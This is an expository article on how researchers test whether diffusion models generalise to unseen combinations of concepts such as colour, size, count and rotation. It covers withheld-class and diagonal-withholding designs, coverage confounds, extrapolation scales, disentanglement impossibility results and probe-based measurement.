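# Testing Whether Generative Models Generalise Beyond Their Training Data

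## What it means for a generative model to generalise beyond its training data

A generative model is a program, now usually a neural network, that produces new examples, such as images, audio or text, resembling those in its training set. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal in terms of probability. The training examples are treated as samples from an unknown distribution, and training adjusts the network until the distribution of its outputs is close to the unknown one. The trained network can then generate any number of new examples.

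It is hard to tell whether a generative model's outputs are new in any interesting sense just by looking at them. A network that has learned colour and size as separate properties can, in principle, put any colour on an object of any size, but on ordinary requests it may look no better than a network that returns lightly altered versions of its training pictures. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make requests that the training set does not cover, and they need to define "does not cover" carefully.

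### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the evidence on this question comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave a training procedure short enough to state in full. Pick an image x₀ from the training set. Pick a step t at random between 1 and T (they used T = 1,000). Draw random noise ε of the same dimensions as the image, and mix the two:

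xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ follows a fixed schedule and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so a small t leaves the image almost intact and the largest t leaves almost pure noise. The network takes the noisy image and the step number t and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. Training repeats this many times, adjusting the weights each time to reduce the loss.

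Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of that estimate and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. After T steps, a clean image remains. The starting noise differs every time, and so does the image, so the method produces some novelty by default.

Conditioning lets the user influence what appears in the image. The network gets an additional input that describes the image, such as a class label, a caption or a list of numbers. During training each image comes with its own description, and during sampling the user supplies one. Many models also use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the description's effect. As Lai and colleagues explain, training then replaces the description with a blank some of the time (typically 10%), so that one network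 learns to denoise both with and without it. The sampler combines the two predictions, with weight ω on the conditional one and 1 − ω on the unconditional one. Setting ω above 1 pushes outputs closer to the description and usually makes them less varied.

The network receives a condition as numbers, so a user can supply one that never occurred in training and still get an output. But the training loss averages only over the images and conditions in the training set, so it does not directly constrain the output for other conditions. That output depends on the architecture, the course of the optimisation and how the new condition relates to the old ones, and researchers have to determine it by experiment.

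### The small blue circle

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) built about the simplest experiment for studying this question. A short program draws images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one circle at a random position. The experimenter chooses the circle's colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). Colour and size are concepts, meaning properties that vary in the data and that the experimenter can set separately. The program that turns chosen concept values into an image is the data-generating process. A concept class is the set of all images that share specified concept values, such as every image of a small blue circle, wherever the circle appears.

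Park and colleagues used two concepts with two values each, which gave four classes. They generated 2,048 images per class, trained on three classes and withheld the fourth.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | trained (class 00) | trained (class 01) |
| Small | trained (class 10) | withheld (class 11) |

The model's condition is a vector of concept values, with colour given as three numbers for red, green and blue. "Red" covers a small region of colours. In one version, the red component lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the other two between 0.1 and 0.3. After training, the experimenter enters the numbers for small and blue and examines the output.

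The training set contains small circles and blue circles, but the experimenter withheld small blue circles, so every small circle is red and every blue circle is large. A third of the images are blue and a third are small. If size and colour varied independently, about one image in nine would be both, but none is. The rule "small circles are red" therefore fits the training images exactly as well as the rule "size and colour vary separately", and the two rules disagree only about the withheld class.

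### Four ways for an output to be new

People use "new" in at least four senses. The weakest is a new image of a class in the training data. For example, a large red circle is new in this sense if no training image has one at that position. Producing it requires only the variety in that class's training images.

Interpolation means generating an unseen value that lies between trained ones. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on circles whose radii were the 16 whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. Generating a circle of radius 12.5 would be interpolation, because the model was trained on radii of 12 and 13 and may only need to blend smoothly between them.

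The small blue circle is a case of compositional generalisation, which means generating an unseen combination of values that each appeared in training. Sethi and colleagues call this "compositional interpolation", because each value alone lies within the trained range. The name can be slightly misleading, because averaging the trained conditions cannot produce the new one. If one plots size against colour, the trained classes sit at three corners of a square, and the fourth lies outside the triangle they span. The model has to apply the effect of changing colour, which it saw only on large circles, to small ones.

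Extrapolation means generating a value outside the trained range, such as radius 25 for the model trained on radii from 5 to 20. Such a value has trained neighbours on only one side, and a characteristic failure is that the model can produce the nearest value it was trained on, such as a circle of radius 20. Requests can combine these forms of novelty. When Sethi and colleagues test pairs of concepts, they score cases where one value is outside its trained range separately from cases where both are.

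It isn't always clear whether a test requires extrapolation or only filling a gap in the training data. For rotation, Sethi and colleagues train on every whole degree from 45° to 315° and count the remaining angles as extrapolation. But angles wrap around, so 0° lies between the trained angles 315° and 45°. Their model receives each angle as its sine and cosine, which preserves this circularity, so no test angle is more than 45° from a trained one. The same test could fairly be described as filling a gap. That doesn't make the experiment worse, but success at 0° is a different achievement from success at radius 25, though both are called extrapolation.

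Theory also does not settle in advance which of these forms of generalisation a model will achieve. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, and tested length generalisation, which here means generating more objects than any training image contains. Only some models succeeded. In those models, the denoising at each location depended on only a few of the pixels and a few of the conditions. When Bradley built that restriction into a model that had failed, it succeeded.

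Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, they argue that ordinary conditional diffusion models often cannot generate unseen compositions at all, and they conjecture that in certain settings no adjustment at sampling time can efficiently fix this. They reason that the network's denoising estimates are badly wrong when the target lies far from the trained classes, so a more careful sampler only follows those wrong estimates more accurately. They support the conjecture with theoretical arguments and experiments, but it covers only particular settings and does not contradict Bradley's successes.

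### Concept space and capability, defined

To say exactly what the small-blue-circle model has or hasn't learned, Park and colleagues give two definitions. The first describes where the concepts live. Take a data-generating process

𝒢 : 𝒵 → 𝒳, with 𝒢 invertible, z ~ P(𝒵) and P(z) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_d)

Here z is a vector of d concept values, 𝒵 is the space of such vectors, and 𝒳 is the space of observations, in this case images. The concept space 𝒮 is the set of all z that P can yield.

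The process picks a value for each concept independently of the others, then turns the list of values into an image, and no two lists give the same image. Each concept is an axis, and each possible image has one place in the space. Because the concepts are independent, an experimenter can change the colour and leave the size alone. Because the process is invertible, the concept values can in principle be read off an image, which makes measurement possible. In practice, a separately trained classifier or a fixed computation does the reading. Strictly, position must also count as a concept, even if nobody is interested in it, since two small red circles in different places are different images.

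Independence holds for the process, which can produce all four classes, but not for the training set, which is a selection from the process's output with one class missing. The definition describes the full space of possible images, and the experiment measures how much of that space a model recovers from part of it.

The second definition says what it would be to have learned a concept. A concept class C is a set of concept vectors in which some coordinates have fixed values. Classes C and C′ differ in the kth concept if

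for every z in C there is a z′ in C′ with z′[k] ≠ z[k], and z′[i] = z[i] for all i ≠ k

A model has the capability to alter the kth concept if, for any class C it saw in training, it can produce samples from the class C′ that differs from C in the kth concept.

A model can alter colour if it can take any kind of object it was trained on and produce the same kind in the other colour. Most cases in the example are trivial. Changing large red to large blue doesn't show generalisation, because the model trained on both. The informative test of altering colour is changing small red to small blue, and for altering size it is changing large blue to small blue. Both should produce the withheld class, so counting failures there doesn't show which concept the model got wrong. The experimenter has to measure colour and size separately on each output.

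The definition doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as one that "can produce" the samples, so experimenters have to choose a threshold. To measure how fast models learn, Park and colleagues use 80% accuracy on the withheld class. The definition also doesn't specify how the experimenter gets the model to produce the samples. Both ordinary conditioning and intervening on the model's internal representations count, so a model can have an ability that ordinary requests don't bring out.

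Park and colleagues concede that the framework fits simple properties best. Real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. "Riding", for example, is a relation between a rider and a horse, and it is not obvious what it would mean to vary it while holding everything else fixed.

### Why novelty alone proves little

Checking whether a model's outputs appear in its training set is not enough to show that it generalises. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) explain why by separating novelty, meaning that outputs aren't copies of training data, from fidelity, meaning that outputs match the true distribution. What people informally call generalisation requires both. The check tests only for novelty, so a model that emits pure noise would pass despite having no fidelity. Testing only for fidelity would also be insufficient, because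 a model that copies its training data has high fidelity.

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would memorise its training images and produce near-copies of them. Practical models mostly avoid this because training stops first. Marion and Wu cite two independent studies in which the number of training steps before memorisation sets in grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. An absence of copies is therefore expected from ordinary training on a large dataset, and is very weak evidence that the model has learned any particular concept.

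The usual checks for copying are also narrow. Marion and Wu's check represents each image as a list of features and counts an output as memorised if its similarity to the closest training image is above 0.6. Passing shows only that an output has no close match in the training set. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) documents "spurious" samples, which pass but fall between memorised samples and truly novel ones. They arise when the model starts to mix training images together. They duplicate nothing in the training set, but the same ones sometimes appear repeatedly among the model's outputs, as memorised images do.

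Novelty and fidelity together are not enough to show that a model generalises over concepts. Suppose a model is asked for a small blue circle and produces a crisp small red circle at a position that no training image has. The output is not a copy and would fit in the training set, but it is the wrong colour. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, where the model responds to an unseen condition by generating something like one of its trained classes. Detecting it requires comparing the concept values in the request with those in the output.

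### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

We can only tell whether a model has generalised if we know what its training set contained. If a commercial image generator produces a small blue circle when prompted for one, that doesn't show generalisation, because the training data may well include thousands of small blue circles. Sethi and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks for text-to-image models cannot distinguish generalisation from retrieval of familiar patterns, because the training distributions are hidden.

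Work on recognition shows most clearly how much this can matter. CLIP, which matches images with captions and generates nothing, did strikingly well on drawings, paintings and other "renditions" of objects. Many researchers took this as generalisation, because earlier models trained on photographs had struggled with the same test images. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the sort of web-scraped data that CLIP models train on. In a collection of about 200 million images, at least 7.9%, or some 16 million, were renditions. An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of that pruned set was still renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, its performance on renditions dropped noticeably.

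The same thing has happened to tests of robustness to damaged images. Blur and JPEG artefacts were once outside the training data of vision models, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale datasets are full of both. An old benchmark that uses these distortions can therefore stop testing whether a model generalises beyond its training data. Li and colleagues had to devise six new distortions that fall outside web-scale datasets.

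*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that a large model's pretraining may already cover many basic elements, in which case many apparently novel requests are closer to unseen combinations of those elements than to unseen concepts. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it for a given request without the training data.

Whether a request is out-of-distribution, then, depends on both the training set and the chosen set of concepts. Relative to the three trained classes, with size and colour as the concepts, a small blue circle is out-of-distribution. If small blue circles are added to the training set, the same request is for a seen class. It is also in-distribution if the training set stays the same but colour is the only concept, because the training set already contains blue. The share of new images that count as out-of-distribution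 can range from almost none, with a coarse enough list of concepts, to almost all, with a list that includes details such as exact position and exact shade.

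## Choosing the concepts and withholding part of the data

Building training data around known concepts and then checking what a generative model does with them goes back at least to *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao et al., 2018). Zhao and colleagues took the idea from cognitive psychology, where experimenters study how people generalise by showing them carefully built stimuli. They defined "probing features", functions φ₁ to φₖ that each take an image and return one value, such as the number of objects in it. Other features give the shape, colour, size and location of each object.

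Applying these functions to the training images gives a distribution over feature values, p(z), and applying them to the model's outputs gives another, q(z). The experimenter controls p(z) by building the training set, then examines how q(z) differs from it. Zhao and colleagues ask, for example, how many colours of circle a training set must contain before the model generates circles in every colour. Suppose the set contains squares in ten colours and circles in only three of them. Then p(z) is zero for circles in the other seven colours. If q(z) is above zero for those circles, the model has combined the circle shape with colours that appeared only on squares in training.

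Zhao and colleagues were surprised to get fairly consistent results from very different models and training objectives. This is some reason to expect findings to transfer between model families, but a weak one for diffusion models, because the work came out two years before Ho and colleagues published their training procedure.

Comparing p(z) with q(z) works even for a model that takes no instructions. Most later experiments use conditional models, which the experimenter can ask directly for a withheld value or combination. These experiments differ mainly in which concepts they use and which part of the data they withhold, and both choices affect what a success or failure means.

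### Choosing the concepts

Park and colleagues wrote a program with six concepts, which are shape, horizontal position, vertical position, colour, size and background colour. In the small-blue-circle experiment, the condition specifies only colour and size, although position also varies.

Two concepts with separate settings in the program can still be linked in the image. Sethi and colleagues set size with a single number for all four shapes. At size 10, a circle has a radius of 10 pixels, a square or triangle has sides of 20, and a diamond has corners 10 pixels from its centre. The areas are about 314 pixels for the circle, 400 for the square, 173 for the triangle and 200 for the diamond. A model that has seen size 10 only on circles and squares must work out what that number means for a triangle. Sethi and colleagues suggest that this may make unseen pairings of size and shape harder to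 learn. A low score on these pairings could therefore reflect how size was defined as much as the model's ability to combine concepts.

Counting has a similar problem. If all the objects are identical, the total coloured area grows in proportion to their number, so a model could match the area without representing the number. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses identical spheres for counting, but it also includes a version in which each object's shape, size and colour vary at random. This variation weakens the link between number and area, and the models counted less accurately on this version.

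Photographs give the experimenter less choice. CelebA contains celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as gender, smiling and wearing a hat. Park and colleagues chose gender and smiling for one experiment because all four combinations were reasonably common, and they sampled 30,000 images of each. In another, they used gender and hats, with women in hats as the class to generalise to. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* also tests unseen combinations on CelebA, as well as on coloured handwritten digits. Experimenters cannot change only the hat in a CelebA portrait, as they could in an image generated by a program. Wrong labels can also let the withheld class into the training set. If 1% of the images in a class of 30,000 were mislabelled, up to 300 could belong to the withheld class.

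### The missing corner

The small-blue-circle experiment, with three of four classes in training, uses the simplest split, and a short calculation shows how strongly it ties size to colour. Let B be 1 for blue circles and 0 for red ones, and let S be 1 for small circles and 0 for large ones. B and S each equal 1 in a third of the training images, and never in the same one. Then:

mean of B = mean of S = 1/3, and mean of B · S = 0

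covariance = 0 − (1/3)(1/3) = −1/9

variance of B = variance of S = (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9

correlation = (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5

If all four classes were present in equal numbers, the correlation would be 0, consistent with the independence assumed in the definition of concept space.

Changing the proportions of the remaining classes can't make size and colour independent while the withheld class stays empty, but it can weaken the correlation between them. If 80% of the images show large red circles and the other two classes make up 10% each, the correlation is about −0.11. However, the model then sees far fewer small circles and blue circles.

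A low correlation between concepts also doesn't make the test easy. Park and colleagues extended the design to three concepts by adding background colour. They trained on a base class, 000, and the three classes that differ from it in one concept (001, 010 and 100). They tested on 011, 101 and 111, so the model had to combine changes that appeared only one at a time in training. With equal classes, the correlation between any two of these concepts is −1/3. If the same design is used with d concepts, the correlation is −1/d and the share of combinations in training is (d + 1)/2^d. With ten concepts, the correlation would be only −0.1, but the training set would contain just 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

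### Withholding diagonals of a grid

Two values per concept leave little room to vary how much data is missing, so Jeong and colleagues use ten values per concept, which gives a grid of 100 combinations. Their data generator, MOSAIC, renders three-dimensional scenes of simple objects that are seen from above and don't overlap. In one task, the concepts are the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube. In another, they are the colour of a set of identical spheres and their number, from one to ten. In the third, they are the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere. Each of the ten directions covers 18 degrees, with an 18-degree gap before the next.

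Jeong and colleagues withhold whole diagonals of the grid. A diagonal takes one cell from each row, moving one column to the right each time and wrapping round at the edge, so it contains exactly one cell from every row and every column. Removing a diagonal leaves every value with one fewer partner, so all the values stay equally common. They withhold 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals and generate more images of the remaining pairs to keep the size of the training set almost constant.

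| Diagonals withheld | Pairs in training | Partners for each value | Images per pair | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 1,111 | 99,990 |
| 3 | 70 | 7 | 1,428 | 99,960 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The design is neat, but Jeong and colleagues remove neighbouring diagonals, so the gaps form a band. This matters when a concept has a natural order, as counts do. With five diagonals gone, red spheres appear only in groups of two to six. A request for ten red spheres is a new pairing of familiar values, because the model has seen ten spheres in other colours, but ten is also well outside the range of counts it has seen in red. Cyan spheres appear in groups of one, two, eight, nine and ten, so the missing counts fall between ones the model has seen. An average over all the withheld cells mixes counts outside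 the seen range with counts inside it. Removing every other diagonal would have spread the gaps out. The two-colour task avoids the problem because the order of the colours in the list is arbitrary.

### Drawing combinations at random

Sethi and colleagues call their framework the Visual Generative Lab (VGL). In it they choose the training combinations at random and vary the coverage, the share of all possible combinations that appears in training. They sort every request into one of four categories:

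- A: the model trained on this combination.
- B: the model trained on both values, but never together.
- C: one value lies outside its trained range.
- D: both values do.

For size and position, for example, the training set includes circles with radii of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 pixels but excludes radii of 16 and 18. It also excludes the rightmost column of a five-by-five grid of positions. A circle of radius 10 in the centre belongs to A or B, depending on the draw. A circle of radius 18 belongs to C if it is in the centre and to D if it is in the rightmost column. The training set covers every colour and shape, so that pair has only A and B.

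Category B tests are valid only if both values appear somewhere in the training data. If no training image is purple, a request for a purple triangle tests an unseen value rather than an unseen pairing. The diagonal design always meets this condition, but a random draw may not, and correcting the draw changes the coverage.

Four shapes and eight colours give 32 combinations, so 25% coverage means 8 of them. A random draw of 8 misses between two and three of the twelve values on average, usually colours, because each colour occurs in only four combinations. Sethi and colleagues then add one combination for each missing value. In their draw this brought the total to 11, so the nominal 25% is actually 34%. Each added combination pairs the missing value with the first value of the other concept, so a missed colour appears only on circles, the first shape.

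The correction matters most for small grids. For shape and count, which have only 12 combinations of trained values, a nominal 25% becomes 50% (6 combinations) and a nominal 50% becomes 58% (7 combinations). The second training set has only one more combination than the first, although its nominal coverage is twice as high. Studies that compare coverage levels should report the actual number, as Sethi and colleagues do.

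Even the realised percentage can mislead when grids differ in size. At 25% coverage, each shape appears in two colours on average if there are eight colours, and in four if there are sixteen. The missing corner has 75% coverage, but the model sees small circles in only one colour. The number of partners each value has in training is often easier to interpret and is worth reporting alongside the percentage.

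Chance also matters, since one draw may withhold easier combinations than another. Sethi and colleagues repeated one colour-and-shape experiment with five draws, and the results stayed within the spread they got from changing only the random seed for training. That is reassuring for this pair at 50% coverage, though five draws are not many. Researchers working on language grade the difficulty of a split by its compound divergence, a statistic that compares how often combinations occur in training and in testing.

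### Separating coverage from the amount of data

If every training combination gets the same number of images, raising coverage also raises the total number of images. In their main two-concept experiments, Sethi and colleagues used 312 images per combination of colour and shape. Eleven combinations make about 3,400 images, and 24 would make about 7,500. They also trained for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data, so a larger training set meant more updates to the model's weights. If results improve with coverage in this design, the cause could be the new combinations, the additional images or the longer training.

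The difference in training length also affected how Sethi and colleagues evaluated the models. Researchers usually generate images with a running average of a diffusion model's weights, because it is more stable than the latest weights. That average begins at the random starting weights, which still made up about 12% of it after 21,000 updates. In the shortest runs, using the average cut accuracy on the trained combinations from 100% to below 16%, a drop that could be mistaken for an effect of low coverage. Sethi and colleagues therefore used the latest weights for these models.

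The obvious remedy is to fix the total number of images. MOSAIC does this, and so does a separate set of VGL experiments, which spread 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of colour and shape. With the total fixed, the number of images per combination falls as coverage rises, so a model that does better at higher coverage does so despite training on fewer examples of each combination. In MOSAIC, removing more diagonals means the model trains on each remaining pair more often, so a shortage of images cannot explain a drop in performance.

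Changing the number of combinations covered also changes the total number of images, the number per combination, or both, because the total is the number of combinations times the number of images for each. Using several totals largely solves this problem. In the VGL experiments, 8 combinations in 5,000 images, 16 in 10,000 and 24 in 15,000 all come to 625 images per combination. Readers can therefore compare coverage levels at a fixed total or at a fixed number of images per combination within the same set of results. If coverage has the same effect in both comparisons, that effect is hard to attribute to either the total or the number of images per combination.

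### Keeping the withheld region empty

Withholding a class leaves a gap in the training data only if no training examples are close to that class. In one version of Park and colleagues' images, the red component averages 0.8 for red circles and 0.2 for blue ones and varies by up to 0.1 either way, so no circle has a value between 0.3 and 0.7.

They also wanted versions in which red and blue look more alike, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, to see how the difference between the classes affects learning. If they had kept the variation at 0.1, red would have run from 0.5 to 0.7 and blue from 0.3 to 0.5, so the two ranges would have touched. The training set would then have contained small circles right on the border of blue, and the model might have produced a small blue circle by ordinary interpolation or slight extrapolation.

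So Park and colleagues shrink the variation in proportion to the distance between the class averages. Here that distance falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the variation falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, which leaves a gap between the classes from roughly 0.43 to 0.57. Without this step, comparing similar and dissimilar colours would also mean comparing an easy test with a hard one.

Classifier-free guidance requires a blank condition, an input that stands for "no description". A row of zeros, though a natural choice, means black in a model that takes colour as three numbers, and Park and colleagues found that black was close to the limit of the colours their model could interpolate. They used a row of −1s instead, which no colour can produce.

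### Withholding values outside a range

The remaining design withholds the ends of a single concept's range to test extrapolation, as VGL does for radius, position, rotation and count. The last column gives the distance outside the trained range divided by the width of that range.

| Concept | Trained range | Width | Test values outside it | Distance ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 15 | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 0.07 to 0.67 |
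| Position | a square 36 pixels wide | 36 | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside it | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 270° | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° | below 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 5 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The limits of the test are partly practical. A circle of radius 30 comes within two pixels of each edge of the 64-pixel image, which leaves hardly any room for a larger one.

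The four average scores aren't directly comparable because the concepts were tested at different width-adjusted distances. Every test angle and position lies within a sixth of the trained range's width, and every test count lies farther out than that. Some of the radii are four times as far out as the farthest angle. A model could score worse on counting than on rotation just because the test counts were farther out. Sethi and colleagues therefore also group the test values by adjusted distance and compare concepts within each group. This works for size and rotation, which overlap at short distances, but not for count and rotation, which don't overlap.

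Dividing by the width is only one way to put different concepts on a common scale. It makes one additional circle equivalent to 3 pixels of radius or 54 degrees of rotation, and there is no strong reason to expect those to be equally difficult. It also treats radius 1 as slightly closer to the trained range than radius 25. As a ratio, radius 1 is much more extreme, because it is a fifth of the smallest trained radius, while 25 is only a quarter larger than the largest. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but a claim that models extrapolate one concept better than another still depends on the scale.

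The test values also need to be further from the trained values than the margin of error. VGL counts a position as correct if it is within 2 pixels of the request and an angle if it is within 5 degrees. The nearest position tests lie more than 4 pixels outside the trained square, so a model that produces the nearest trained position always fails them. The interpolation tests for position and rotation are much weaker because they use the midpoints between neighbouring trained values, and trained angles are only one degree apart. A model that could produce only its trained angles would pass every rotation test, so passing gives almost no evidence of smooth interpolation.

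### Do continuous attributes make the test too easy?

Much of the earlier evidence that diffusion models can combine concepts comes from scenes with one object and continuous attributes such as RGB values. Jeong and colleagues object that such attributes implicitly provide dense coverage of combinations, which real data lack. In their own experiments, each value is a separate category. The model receives a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the place of the requested value and 0s elsewhere, so nothing in the input indicates that four lies between three and five.

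The objection confuses the number of values a concept takes with the number of pairings in the training set. Park and colleagues' images include many slightly different reds, but none of them adds an example to the missing corner. The variation does give the model a hint, because some small circles are slightly less red and more blue than others. The model can learn how those colour values affect a small circle and extrapolate towards blue. A model that gets one fixed code for red and another for blue has no such hint. Reducing the variation limits how far the training data extend towards blue, but does not remove the hint.

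Evidence suggests that densely spaced values help. When Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on angles one degree apart, the models got an average of 68% of the angles outside the trained range right, and the worst got 32.3%. One model trained on angles 30 degrees apart got 14.7%. The coarser set also covered a slightly narrower range, but the model trained on it did worse close to its own range too. This tests extrapolation on one concept, though, and doesn't directly show that dense values help a model combine two.

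The form of the condition also matters. When Sethi and colleagues, in another experiment, replaced the number for size with CLIP's encoding of a sentence stating the same value, the model still got every trained radius right, but its accuracy on radii in between fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. This result comes from a single training run, but it bears on the comparison with real data. Photographs vary continuously in colour and size, and captions mostly reduce that variation to a few words, so real data may lack descriptions that vary as smoothly as the images do.

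However, continuous attributes do not seem to be necessary for combining concepts. VGL treats colour and shape as unordered categories, and at 75% coverage the models still produced every withheld combination correctly. Jeong and colleagues' own models did best at pairing sphere and cube colours, which is also a categorical task. The earlier successes should therefore not be attributed to RGB inputs alone. The objection is stronger as a warning against generalising from them, because success with one object, smoothly varying inputs and three of four classes in training is little evidence of how models will handle scenes with several objects where most pairings are missing.

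The claim that real data cover few combinations is plausible, though Jeong and colleagues themselves note that it is hard to establish which combinations a real dataset contains. Their experiments also differ from Park and colleagues' in several ways, including the number of objects, the complexity of the images and the share of combinations withheld. To isolate the effect of continuous attributes, someone would need to train on the same grid twice with the same pairs withheld, once with continuous values and once with categories.

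## Labelling concepts and measuring them in generated images

Withholding a combination of concepts from the training data is a useful test only if the experimenter can tell whether the model has produced that combination. The experimenter needs correct concept values for the training images and a reliable way to measure the same concepts in generated images. An error in either can make a model that generalises look as if it has failed, or the reverse.

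### What ground-truth labels require

A ground-truth label is a concept value that the data-generating process set. Park and colleagues' program sets a circle's size and colour before drawing it, so both are known without looking at the image. Labels that people or classifiers assign to finished images are estimates, and some will be wrong.

The experimenter must also be able to change one concept without changing another. Sethi and colleagues use squares and diamonds as shapes, and their diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees. Rotating these shapes would have turned some squares into diamonds and made their shape labels wrong, so they rotate only a separate object, an arrow.

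Another advantage of the arrow is that it looks different at every angle. A label is useful for testing only if the image shows its value. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a circle after any turn, so no measurement could recover the angle the program used for them.

Different values of a concept should also look different enough that they can't be mistaken for each other when measured. The difference between red and blue in Park and colleagues' images helps with this, as do the gaps between the ten directions that Jeong and colleagues use.

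The measurement has to stay accurate on combinations missing from the training set, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suppose an experimenter detects small circles by looking for a small red patch. This works perfectly on the three trained classes in the small-blue-circle experiment (large red, large blue and small red circles) but misses every small blue circle, so the model would score zero on the withheld class however well it had learned.

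### Why unlabelled images cannot identify the concepts

An algorithm that could discover the concepts from unlabelled images would save a lot of work. Many researchers have tried to build one, in a field called disentangled representation learning. They aim to describe each image by a short list of numbers, one for each concept. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning such a description from unlabelled images is impossible in general without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

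Their theorem starts from two or more concepts that vary independently:

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d), with d > 1

For any such distribution, there are other sets of concepts, ẑ = f(z), that have exactly the same distribution and produce the same images. The thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that f can mix the original concepts so thoroughly that changing any single entry of z changes every entry of ẑ.

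A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program draws circles with size a and brightness b, and picks each from a standard normal distribution, independently of the other. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow standard normal distributions. They determine a and b, so a second program could use u and v as its concepts and draw each image as often as the first program does. But changing u while keeping v fixed changes both size and brightness.

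An algorithm that receives only the images cannot determine which program drew them. A description that separates size from brightness mixes up u and v, and vice versa. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this result holds even with infinite data.

The theorem covers only concepts that vary independently, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real images may have structure that favours size and brightness over u and v. Some learning methods may also settle on the natural description by themselves. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a method may still succeed on a particular dataset.

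Park and colleagues argue that modern generative models separate at least some concepts "despite impossibility results from prior work". There is less conflict than the wording suggests, because their diffusion models receive concept values as conditions during training, and the impossibility results are about methods that receive no such information.

Because of this result, researchers can't run an unsupervised method on a set of images and treat whatever it finds as the true concepts. Someone has to choose size and brightness as the concepts, and then either generate images from values of each or label the images with those values.

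### What existing datasets supply

Several public datasets already come with labels, so researchers don't always have to write their own program.

| Dataset | Images | Source of the labels | Combinations present |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 drawings of flat shapes | the program that drew them | all, once each |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 renderings of solid objects | the program that rendered them | all, once each |
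| CelebA | photographs of celebrities | attributes assigned to existing photographs | whichever the photographs happen to contain |

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists six concepts: shape, size, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position and colour. Its 737,280 images cover every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32). Every shape is white, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model can combine colour with other concepts.

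*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) varies the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, each across ten hues, and the size of the object across eight values. These four factors give 8,000 combinations, each of which appears with 60 combinations of shape and orientation.

Both datasets contain every combination of their concepts, so the experimenter has to remove some combinations before training to test generalisation. This is easy because every image has a complete label. The removed images then serve as correct answers. If the condition specifies all six concepts, each request has exactly one correct image. Leaving a concept such as position out of the condition allows some variety within each class.

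CelebA is the only one of the three datasets with real faces. But nobody set its concept values, and a yes-or-no label for smiling has to cover everything from a faint smile to a broad grin. Park and colleagues also can't calculate the concept signal for CelebA, meaning how strongly the images change when one concept's value changes, because the data-generating process is unknown. They can only guess that gender has a stronger signal than smiling.

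### Measuring concepts with a probe

A probe is a separately trained classifier that reads a concept's value from a generated image. For the circles, Park and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 4,096 images per class with their program. They let colour and size vary as widely as possible without the classes overlapping, so the probe trained on a broad range of reds and blues.
2. They trained a network on these images for 10,000 steps. The network has a separate output for each concept, which gives a probability for each value, such as 0.9 for blue and 0.1 for red. These probabilities are called softmax outputs.
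3. They tested the probe on images that they had kept out of its training, and it was right every time.
4. They trained five diffusion models with different random seeds and generated 32 images from each for a given condition.
5. They averaged the probe's probabilities over all 160 images. The average for colour and the average for size give the condition's position in concept space.

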